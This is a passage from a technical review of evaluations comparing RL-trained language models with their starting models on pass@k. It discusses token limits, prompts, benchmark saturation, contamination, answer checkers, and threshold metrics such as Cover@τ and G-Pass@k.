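| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | k = 15 |

Only the crossing at 32,000 tokens passed Yang's statistical test. The 8,000-token limit hid the crossing by cutting off many of the starting model's responses, and it more than doubled the apparent benefit of training at k = 1. At 16,000 tokens, the curves visibly crossed and the benefit was only slightly inflated. Even at 32,000 tokens, the limit hurt the starting model more than the trained one, so it can't explain the starting model's lead at large k.

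A tight token limit can have the opposite effect when the trained models write more. On two sets of programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL improved on their starting model's pass@1 under a limit of 8,000 tokens, with no supported crossover. Under a limit of 2,000, Yang found that 61% to 82% of the trained models' responses were cut off, compared with 50% of the starting model's. Both trained models scored significantly below the starting model at every k up to 64 under this shorter limit.

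The token limit probably matters little for the main mathematics comparisons by Yue and colleagues. Yang found that at 8,000 tokens, half that limit, only 1.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses were cut off. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its responses, which was enough to keep its RL-trained version ahead at every k up to 128.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, so they may not give an answer in a form that a checker can find. Testers often add worked examples to show a base model the expected format. Yue and colleagues left these out because examples might also help the model reason, and gave both models the prompt from RL training. The RL-trained model had been trained on that prompt thousands of times, unlike the base model. They note that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but still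 solved hard problems when sampled enough times.

This probably lowered the base model's pass@1 considerably. Yue and colleagues report 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 64.6%. The two evaluations differ in several settings, so the prompt may account for only part of the 30-point gap. The gap still greatly changes the apparent benefit of training. The models that Yue and colleagues trained scored about 74% to 76%, about 40 points above their baseline. In the other evaluation, a different RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.9%, a gain of 13 points.

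Zhang and colleagues found that forcing a base model's first word can change its pass@k. Their RL-trained model almost always began with "Alright", so they made the base model begin with the same word and generate the rest itself. On the 120 AIME problems, this raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL training, and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" lowered pass@1 to 11.6%.

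Weak baselines have misled others too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed that reinforcement learning improved reasoning. The papers' scores for the models before reinforcement learning were well below those already published, and this gap accounted for much of the claimed improvement.

Format failures in the base model's answers make training look better at k = 1, and they also lower the base model's score at large k. If the checker can parse only half of the base model's correct answers, the model needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same score, so a crossover that appears at k = 100 would occur before k = 50 with the format fixed. Bad prompts for the base model can therefore delay or hide a crossover, but they can't cause one.

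### "A Sober Look" at evaluation settings

*A Sober Look* measured how sampling settings affect pass@1. Across nine models and three mathematics benchmarks, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable results. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several random seeds.

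Two popular evaluation programs gave one model identical AIME24 scores, but one program gave another model 22.2% and the other gave it 17.7%. With 30 problems and three seeds, that difference is four answers out of 90, so it may be noise.

The study then re-tested published models with settings tuned for each. Most RL-trained versions of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no significant improvement over it. DeepScaleR was the exception, raising AIME24 accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0%. RL training of ordinary Qwen2.5 base models produced clearer gains. A weak or badly configured baseline can account for a large share of a reported improvement, although some improvements remain after careful testing.

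*A Sober Look* also compared pass@k at k = 1, 5 and 10 and found no consistent loss of diversity after RL training. These values of k are too small to settle the question. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME24 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10. Testing at larger k might well have shown a crossover, as Yang's test did on a much larger set of problems.

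### A fairer comparison

*A Sober Look* recommends tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. For pass@k curves, testers would also need to tune the temperature separately for each k, since the best value can change. A fair test could go as follows:

1. Sample both models over the same range of temperatures, for example from 0.2 to 1.4, with and without top-p.
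2. On one set of problems, find the settings that give each model its highest pass@k at each k of interest.
3. On a different set of problems, compare the two models at their chosen settings, with the same number of responses.
4. Report the temperature, top-p, token limit and prompt, along with the share of each model's responses that were cut off or had no readable answer.

The second set of problems is necessary because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If a model were equally good at seven temperatures, and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average, which is more than many of the gaps in dispute.

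Comparing the base and trained models at their own best temperatures would take about 7 million responses, assuming seven temperatures, 1,000 problems and 512 responses per problem from each model. Varying top-p would add more. Yue and colleagues varied the temperature of both models but based their main comparison on a single shared value, while Zhang and colleagues varied only the trained model's temperature and Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe only the base model's. If the base model still led at large k with both models at their own best settings, temperature could no longer explain the crossover. If its lead disappeared, the trained model would still be able to solve the disputed problems, but only at settings not used in the original comparison.

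## How the choice of benchmark creates or hides a crossover

The pass@k curves of the same two models can cross on one benchmark but not on another, even when the sampling settings are well chosen. A crossover can appear or disappear depending on whether the base model already solves almost every problem, whether it saw the problems in pretraining, how the checker marks answers, and whether the benchmark differs from the problems used in RL training.

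### Saturation

Yue and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of MATH500 at k = 256. Training can therefore add at most 19 problems at that k, but it can lose any of the other 481. Suppose RLVR lets a model solve 10% of the problems its base model missed but makes it miss 1% of those the base model solved. On MATH500, the trained model would gain about 2 problems and lose about 5, so it would score below the base model. On a 500-problem benchmark where the base model solves half, it would gain 25 and lose 2 or 3, so it would score above the base model.

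In general, let c be the base model's coverage, g the share of its unsolved problems that training adds, and l the share of its solved problems that training loses. Coverage then changes by

g × (1 − c) − l × c.

At c = 0.962, g must be more than 25 times as large as l before the trained model scores higher than the base model. A small loss on a saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training adds nothing. The best RL algorithm in that test had a net gain of six problems, which could be chance but is nearly a third of the 19 available.

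### MATH-Beyond

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tried to avoid saturation by building a benchmark from problems that base models fail. They started with 53,682 problems in DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, two collections used for RL training. They kept self-contained questions with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice ones, which left 34,515. They then took a random sample of the problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times in a row.

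Every model can also fail a problem because its answer key is wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore kept only problems for which one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, reached the reference answer within two attempts. After they removed questions found in standard test sets, 184 problems remained. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, sampling each model 1,024 times per problem, and kept the 181 problems that at least one model had failed. All eleven models they class as base models, including two distilled models, failed 41 of these problems.

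These are school competition problems, and GPT-5 rated their median difficulty for humans at 4 out of 10. Selecting problems that models fail also brings in some odd ones. One published example asks for an estimate of how many safe walking patterns a six-legged creature has, but the checker accepts only the exact count, 1,416,528. A sample of ten from the hardest 41 includes the same function-counting question twice.

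The main score is the expansion rate, which is the percentage of the starting model's failed problems that the trained model solves. Among the RL-trained models, DeepScaleR had a rate of 5.2%, two versions of ProRL had rates of 7.8% and 9.6%, and Skywork-OR1-7B had a rate of 21.2%. Two Qwen3 models distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning had rates of 58.9% and 66.4%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison between RL and distillation.

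The expansion rate counts only gains, but the paper also reports how many of the 181 problems each model left unsolved, so readers can calculate the losses by subtraction.

| Trained model (all results from October 2025) | Starting model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 66 | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| ProRL, version 1 | 66 | 44 | 9 | 31 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 66 | 39 | 11 | 38 |
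| Skywork-OR1-7B | 82 | 78 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | 69 | 114 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 65 | 129 | 77 | 13 |

The three 1.5-billion-parameter RL-trained models lost three to six times as many problems as they gained. Gains and losses would have been about equal if training had changed nothing, and a sign test rejects that hypothesis with p below 0.001 for each model. This is stronger evidence of lost coverage than any 30-problem exam can give, although it depends on one temperature (0.6) and on answer-only checking. Skywork-OR1-7B's gains and losses are too close to tell apart. The comparison also favours it slightly, because the early screening removed problems that its own starting model solved easily.

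Some of the gains may not be real. A starting model with a 0.05% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so the problem could easily be labeled unsolved. The same model would have a 40% chance of solving it in a second run of 1,024 attempts. An expansion rate of 5% to 10% means little until someone samples the starting model again and subtracts the problems it solves the second time.

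RLVR has difficulty with such problems because GRPO learns only from a group that contains both right and wrong responses. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability of a mixed group of G responses as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain both correct and incorrect ones. A model trained on the problem 20 times would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one such group to learn from. DeepScaleR was probably trained on some of these problems, since part of the benchmark comes from the dataset of the same name.

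### Contamination

A base model may also score well at large k because it has memorized some answers. Benchmark questions and their solutions circulate on the web, and a model pretrained on them can sometimes reproduce the answer. Suppose a base model does so for one problem in one response out of 200. At k = 1,024, it will almost certainly get credit for that problem. If RL training reduces the rate to one response in 5,000, the trained model gets credit only 19% of the time. When it gets no credit, it appears to have lost the ability to solve the problem, even if neither model could ever work out the answer.

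Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had already seen benchmark questions by giving them only the beginning of each one. Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about perfect powers of 2 word for word from the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and then answered it correctly. The rest of the question can't be worked out from that opening, so the model must have seen it before. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question. The table gives the percentage of questions whose ending each model reproduced exactly from the first 60%, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token).

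| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is direct evidence that both Qwen2.5 models had seen many of these questions. It doesn't show how many solutions they remember, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 41.2% of MATH-500 questions after reading only the first 40% of each question.

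Contamination can also inflate the trained model's score at k = 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no comparable gain from the same training. The researchers argue that the random rewards helped Qwen learn the expected answer format and retrieve answers it had already memorized.

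To test this on problems that no model could have seen, they generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Exact matches are rare on long decimals, so they gave partial credit according to the distance between the model's answer a and the reference b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the reference is 100 earns about 0.75. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on new expressions, and its reward rose above the best that the starting model achieved in 16 samples. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement. RLVR can therefore raise scores without help from memory. But 16 samples is a low bar, and the experiment can't say whether the starting model would have caught up at k = 1,024.

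If recall caused the crossover for Qwen2.5, the base model's lead should be larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, since Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, between the two exams. Cai and colleagues trained five models with ordinary RLVR as a comparison for their own method. They report these changes in pass@256, in percentage points:

| Starting model (results from 2026) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
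|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.3 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.3 | +24.4 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −16.7 | −10.0 | −18.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | −3.3 | +3.3 | +6.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B fits the contamination account, with a loss on the older exam and none on the newer one, but that loss is only four problems, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model shows no loss on either exam. The Llama result is harder to reconcile with contamination because the base version reproduced almost none of the MATH-500 or AIME 2024 questions, yet the instruction-tuned version lost far more coverage than any Qwen model, including about 91 problems on MATH-500. In 2025, Yue and colleagues also found crossovers for Llama-3.1-8B. Recall may inflate the base model's lead for Qwen2.5 on older benchmarks, but crossovers also occur where there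 is little sign of recall.

### Unit tests and free-form answers

Programming benchmarks are a useful control for lucky guesses, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every unit test. Yue and colleagues therefore treat their programming results as a reliable measure of coverage, and these results are their strongest reply to the objection that base models succeed by guessing.

CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, an RL model trained on about 12,000 programming problems, showed the same trend as in mathematics when compared with its instruction-tuned starting model on LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks. The 279 LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, and most are newer than Qwen2.5, so recall is also an unlikely explanation. DeepCoder-14B, a stronger RL-trained model that started from a distilled one, showed the same trend on LiveCodeBench.

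Minerva gives similar support from outside programming, because guessing, noise and recall all explain its crossover poorly. Its quantitative problems often have free-form answers, such as an expression or a physical quantity, so a model can't guess from a short list of whole numbers. The 32-billion-parameter base model leads by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems, which exceeds the worst-case margin of error from sampling noise of about 8.4 points. Contamination is also unlikely, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models could complete only one Minerva question each.

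A weak test suite can pass a wrong program. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at zero, so that it fails only when all the numbers are negative. If the suite has no such test, the wrong program counts as a solution, and a larger k gives the model more chances to write one. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the other two programming benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used, add tests to older benchmarks to catch such programs.

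Checkers of free-form answers more often make the opposite mistake and reject correct ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe seven ways in which common checkers fail. Some read only the first or last boxed answer, so they miss half of "5 or 13". Others reject "5, 3, 4" when the key lists "3, 4, 5", even though the order doesn't matter. Seven of the eight checkers in their study made this mistake. Such errors can distort a comparison if one model has learned to write answers in the form the checker accepts and the other hasn't.

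### The contrary result of AceReason-Nemotron

*AceReason-Nemotron* (May 2025) reports the opposite result, with gains over the starting model that persist from pass@64 to pass@1024. It concludes that RL let the model solve problems it previously could not. Wen and colleagues found mostly the same when they tested the 7-billion-parameter version on LiveCodeBench. Correct programs are hard to guess, so luck can't easily explain a lasting lead by either model.

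Differences between the starting models explain only part of the disagreement. AceReason-Nemotron began from distilled models that already wrote long chains of thought, while CodeR1 began from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But the 14-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron and DeepCoder both began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Yue and colleagues saw the usual narrowing for DeepCoder, so a distilled start doesn't guarantee a lasting gain.

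The training differed in several ways that could matter:

- The developers of AceReason-Nemotron trained first on about 49,000 mathematics problems and only then on 8,520 programming problems. The mathematics stage alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 from 53.1% to 58.9%.
- In the later mathematics stages they removed problems that the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts, so training concentrated on problems it usually failed.
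- They updated the model only once per batch of responses. In early trials with two or four updates, the entropy of its output collapsed within about 100 steps.
- They wrote test cases for edge cases and extreme inputs, so that wrong programs would rarely earn a reward, and left out problems with several valid outputs, where a simple checker might reject a correct program.

Training on hard problems and keeping the output varied are plausible ways to preserve coverage, but the developers changed these choices together and mostly measured single-attempt accuracy when testing them individually. So the evidence doesn't show which choice, if any, kept the trained model ahead at large k. Still, RLVR doesn't always produce a crossover on programming problems, and whether it does depends on the training recipe.

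### When the test differs from the training

The Minerva crossover could still come from a mismatch between training and test problems. The RL training used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition mathematics from the MATH training set, while Minerva includes many physics problems. A model trained for hundreds of steps on one kind of problem may get worse at another without losing any ability on the first.

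A trained model may also score lower only because it has lost the habit of writing answers in the form the benchmark accepts. Suppose a base model solves a physics problem in 2% of its responses and writes the result in an acceptable form in half of those, so its success rate is 1% and its pass@128 is 72%. After training on problems with whole-number answers, the model solves the problem in 10% of its responses but rounds the result to a whole number in all but 1% of those. Its success rate is now 0.1% and its pass@128 is 12%. The benchmark shows a large loss even though the model has become five times as likely to find the solution.

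Wen and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the training data and the benchmark when DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had trained only on integer answers, showed no gain on Minerva. Reading the trained model's responses to the problems that only the base model solved could test this. If the responses gave the right value in the wrong form, the model would have failed only on format. If the physics was wrong, the model would have lost some ability to solve these problems, but that would support a claim about forgetting outside the training domain, not about reasoning in general.

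A mismatch between the training problems and the benchmark can't explain every crossover. In the longest training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell even on the training problems and on held-out problems from the same collection.

ProRL's results can depend heavily on the task. Its developers trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and claimed in the title of their 2025 paper that this expands reasoning boundaries, though the gains they found vary by task. Later tests also give mixed results. Yang found a supported crossover for ProRL on competition mathematics but none on programming problems with an 8,000-token limit. On MATH-Beyond, the longer-trained version gained two more problems than the earlier version but lost seven more.

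The variation makes sense if RLVR helps most where the starting model has a low but usable success rate and the training covers the same skill. The artificial algebra problems of Wang and colleagues meet both conditions, and their models made large gains. Competition mathematics leaves less room for improvement because pretraining and distillation have already covered it heavily. An average over several benchmarks can favour either model, depending on how many benchmarks of each kind the tester includes.

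### Curriculum training with a teacher

Cai and colleagues designed their 2026 method for problems that ordinary RLVR can't learn from. They sample the model up to 256 times on each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They choose 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, including some that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and some that it never solves. They train the model to imitate solutions to these problems written by a stronger model. Next they train the model with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to give enough successes to learn from. They repeat this cycle three times.

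Across five models and three benchmarks, the trained models' pass@256 was an average of 9.8 points higher than that of the starting models. The trained models solved the problem in 226 of the 538 cases where the starting model had failed. The reported totals imply that they failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded. Unlike the RL-trained models on MATH-Beyond, these models gained far more solved problems than they lost.

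Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, however. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a distilled reasoning model, but it scored 0% on AIME 2024 at k = 1 and only 16.7% at k = 256. An older distilled model of similar size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averages 55.5% on single attempts in *AceReason-Nemotron*'s evaluation. The newer model may have run out of tokens or failed to give its answers in a readable form. Training that fixed such a fault would raise pass@256 without improving the reasoning. The paper's figures also disagree in places. The benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that it failed 53 of the 560 problems before training, while the problem-by-problem count gives 86.

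Even if the gains are real, they don't come from RL alone. The teacher supplies only 60 to 103 solutions per model over the three rounds, but these target the problems on which RLVR has no successes to reward. The result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that imitating a stronger model can widen coverage. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR. They don't test a model that only imitated the teacher or one that followed the curriculum without a teacher, so the contribution of RL remains unknown.

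Their ordinary RLVR models are a better test of RL alone. Those models' pass@256 scores rose in 7 of the 15 comparisons, fell in 6 and tied in 2, with an average change of −0.5 points.

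## Measures that require more than one success

In every comparison so far, one correct response has been enough to count a problem as solved, even if it took 5,120 attempts, as in the AceReason-Nemotron dispute. Other measures require a minimum success rate, which can reverse the models' ranking.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ:

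Cover@τ = (number of problems with pᵢ ≥ τ) / N.

Suppose a model's success rates on four problems are 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 and 0. Its Cover@0.01 is 75%, its Cover@0.2 is 50% and its Cover@0.8 is 25%. A low threshold measures the share of problems the model solves at least occasionally, and a high one measures the share it solves dependably.

### Pass@k as an average of Cover@τ

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a single problem, the function 1 − (1 − t)^k is zero at t = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − t)^(k−1), so

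1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − t)^(k−1) dt.

A problem therefore collects the weight k(1 − t)^(k−1) from every threshold t up to its own success rate. At a given threshold, the share of problems that collect the weight is Cover@t. Averaging over the benchmark gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights integrate to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution, which is also the distribution of the smallest of k random numbers between 0 and 1. Another way to see the result is to simulate each response by drawing one of these numbers and counting the response as correct if its number is at most p. At least one of the k responses is then correct exactly when the smallest number is at most p.

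| k | Weight on thresholds below 0.01 | Weight on thresholds above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 8 | 8% | 17% |
| 32 | 28% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 72% | under 0.0001% |
| 1,024 | over 99.99% | practically none |

At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 1,024 the score depends almost entirely on whether each problem's success probability p is above a few tenths of a percent.

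If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. A crossover in pass@k therefore requires the Cover@τ curves to cross too. Chen Yang proves the stronger result that the pass@k curves cannot cross more often than the underlying distributions of success rates do.

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Model A's pass@k rises to 94% at k = 4 and 99.6% at k = 8, while model B's stays at 50%. On Cover@τ, A scores 100% at thresholds up to 0.5 and zero above that, and B scores 50% at every threshold above zero. A has the higher pass@k at every k above 1, although only B solves any problem reliably.

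They conclude that Cover@τ is more informative than pass@k. This is true for any single k, but the full pass@k curve determines the distribution of success rates and so contains the same information. Model B's flat line, for instance, can only come from success rates of exactly 0 and 1. In practice, though, papers tend to base their arguments on large k, where pass@k gives almost no weight to most thresholds.

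### The OMEGA experiments

Dragoi and colleagues tested the measure on OMEGA, a set of program-generated mathematics problems whose answers are less likely to have leaked. Their starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so "base" here means an instruction-tuned model. They trained it with several RL algorithms, including GRPO and KL-Cov, a variant that restrains the updates most likely to reduce variety in the model's output.

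One task is about probability, and its test set contains only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the starting model reaches a pass@k of 100%, as blind guessing would. Its Cover@τ on the same problems has already dropped a long way by τ = 0.2.

The task also has an out-of-distribution split, with problems of a different kind from those in training. On this split, the base model is well ahead of the trained models on pass@k at large k, and it also leads on Cover@τ at thresholds below 0.01. By τ = 0.025 its Cover@τ score has dropped sharply, and GRPO and KL-Cov do best overall. The crossover therefore remains, but the base model's lead comes from problems that it solves less than about 2% of the time.

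A threshold this low doesn't rule out guessing. A model that guessed uniformly among 30 answers would be right 3.3% of the time on every problem, so it would score 100% at τ = 0.025 and zero at τ = 0.04. To exclude guesses, τ has to be higher than the rate at which they succeed.

Dragoi and colleagues then averaged the out-of-distribution results over five OMEGA tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
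|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models cover more problems than the starting model at both thresholds, and the relative gap is much wider at 0.8. Of the problems each model solves at least 20% of the time, the starting model solves only about one in 14 at least 80% of the time, compared with about one in two for GRPO and two in three for KL-Cov. A researcher who defined the reasoning boundary as Cover@0.2 would conclude that RLVR had expanded it.

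The choice of threshold also changes how the algorithms rank. GRPO ties for second place at τ = 0.2 and comes fourth at τ = 0.8. On an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another generated collection, GRPO leads at τ = 0.2 with 66.0%, while KL-Cov leads at τ = 0.8 with 56.3%. PPO is only 0.7 points behind KL-Cov at τ = 0.8, so KL-Cov's lead is weak evidence that it performs better.

### Estimating a threshold from few samples

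Cover@τ is harder to estimate than pass@k. Testers use each problem's observed success rate in place of its true rate p, so problems with p near τ are easily misclassified. As with pass@k when k exceeds the number of samples n, no unbiased estimator exists. Any estimator's expected value is a polynomial in p, and a polynomial cannot jump from 0 to 1 at τ.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, use 16 responses per problem, so a success-rate threshold of τ = 0.05 requires one success and τ = 0.10 requires two. The test at τ = 0.05 is therefore the same as the one for pass@16, although the measure is meant to be stricter. At τ = 0.10, a problem with a true success rate of 5% passes 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% fails 28% of the time.

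Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 240 geometry problems. Picking the best copy for each problem seemed to raise Cover@0.10 by 11.3 points over the best single copy. Most of that gain was not evidence that the copies had specialised, because an average gain of 9.6 points remained when the researchers randomly shuffled each problem's correct and incorrect marks among the five copies. With 64 new responses per copy, the apparent gain fell to 5.8 points, of which shuffling reproduced 4.7. A claim that two models "reliably" solve different problems therefore needs far more than 16 samples per problem.

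### G-Pass@k and majority voting

A related measure came out ten months before Cover@τ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, define G-Pass@k as the chance that at least a share τ of k responses is correct. With c correct responses among n, the estimate for one problem is

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from ⌈τk⌉ to c,

where ⌈τk⌉ is τk rounded up. When τ is close to zero, one success is enough and the formula reduces to pass@k. At τ = 1, all k responses must be correct.

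G-Pass@k makes the cut-off more gradual. A problem with a success rate of 0.4 contributes nothing to Cover@0.5, but its probability of producing at least 8 correct responses out of 16, which is 0.28, is added to the G-Pass@16 total at τ = 0.5. In return, the estimator is unbiased for any k up to n, by the same argument as for pass@k.

Liu and colleagues drew 48 responses per problem on LiveMathBench, a set of recent competition and examination problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.5% on G-Pass@16 at τ = 0.5, 27.2% at τ = 0.75 and 16.0% at τ = 1. The paper fairly describes such drops as instability, but τ = 1 is a severe requirement. A model that answers a problem correctly 95% of the time will get all 16 responses right only 44% of the time.

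Majority voting has an implicit threshold when it returns an answer only if more than half the responses agree on it. With many responses, this rule is right on the problems where p exceeds 0.5, so the measure is nearly the same as Cover@0.5. The more common rule returns the most frequent answer and has no fixed threshold, because a right answer with 20% of the votes can win if the wrong votes are split among enough different answers. In the data of *When More Sampling Hurts*, the right answer was the most common one for 45% of problems but had an outright majority for only 20%.

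More samples can make a vote for the most common answer less accurate. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the remaining 30% is spread thinly over other answers. A single response is right 30% of the time, but a vote over a thousand responses is almost never right, even though pass@1000 is practically 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* found that the voting score levelled off after about 64 responses, while coverage kept rising. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) tries to recover correct minority answers by training a model to combine the candidate solutions instead of counting them.

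### Reliability is not reachability

A threshold measures reliability, meaning how often a model succeeds. The dispute over RLVR is largely about reachability, meaning whether the model can produce a solution at all. Cover@0.2 doesn't measure reachability, because a valid solution that appears once in 100 attempts doesn't count toward the score. The score would therefore stay the same if training eliminated a hundred such solutions.

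A threshold also cannot distinguish rare sound reasoning from rare luck, since both fall below it, and bad reasoning can still meet it. A model that has memorised an answer, or that always makes the same two mistakes that cancel out, may be right 90% of the time and pass every threshold up to 0.9. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that they check only final answers, and suggest combining the threshold with a check of the reasoning like the one in CoT-Pass@K.

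In Chen Yang's data, the results on two AIME 2024 problems can be correctly described as either a loss or a gain from RL training, depending on τ. The starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts, or 11%. The RL-trained model, ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. At τ = 0.1, the starting model covers both problems and ProRL covers one, so training seems to have lost a problem. At τ = 0.2, the starting model covers neither and ProRL still covers one, so training seems to have gained a problem.

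Chen Yang also looked at problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts. Most became easier after training, and the median success rate rose by a factor of two to seven. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, on which the trained model had no successes. Cover@0.2 would miss nearly all of these changes, because even a sevenfold increase from 1 in 128 gives a success rate of only 5.5%.

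*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 released RL models with their starting models, at eight attempts per problem. It splits each change in pass@1 into finishing within the token limit, reliability (being right once finished), and reach. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that its starting model finished but got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished but got wrong all eight times. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Where the starting models already finished nearly all their responses, most of the gain was in reliability.

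Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five held up when Shan Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. This is good evidence that gains in single-attempt accuracy mostly come from problems the starting model could already solve sometimes. Allowing only eight attempts makes the result more convincing, because a starting model with a 1% success rate fails all eight 92% of the time, so the method tends to overstate how many problems are newly solvable. However, reach is a net figure, so a small value could result from gains and losses of similar size.

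### Which measure to use, and when rare successes matter

The measures differ most in how they treat rare successes. The table shows the credit each gives for a problem that a model solves 1% of the time and for one it solves 60% of the time. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is G-Pass@k at τ = 1.

| Measure | Question it answers | p = 1% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often is a single response right? | 1% | 60% |
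| pass@128 | Will 128 attempts include a right answer? | 72% | 100% |
| Cover@0.2 | Is the model right at least a fifth of the time? | 0% | 100% |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | Will at least half of 16 attempts be right? | 0% | 86% |
| pass^16 | Will all 16 attempts be right? | 0% | 0.03% |
| Majority vote, many samples | Does the right answer get over half the votes? | 0% | 100% |

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. It reserves pass@k for tasks such as programming, where unit tests can identify a working solution. Training can improve one measure without the other. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, fine-tuning a model noticeably raised pass^k but barely changed pass@k.

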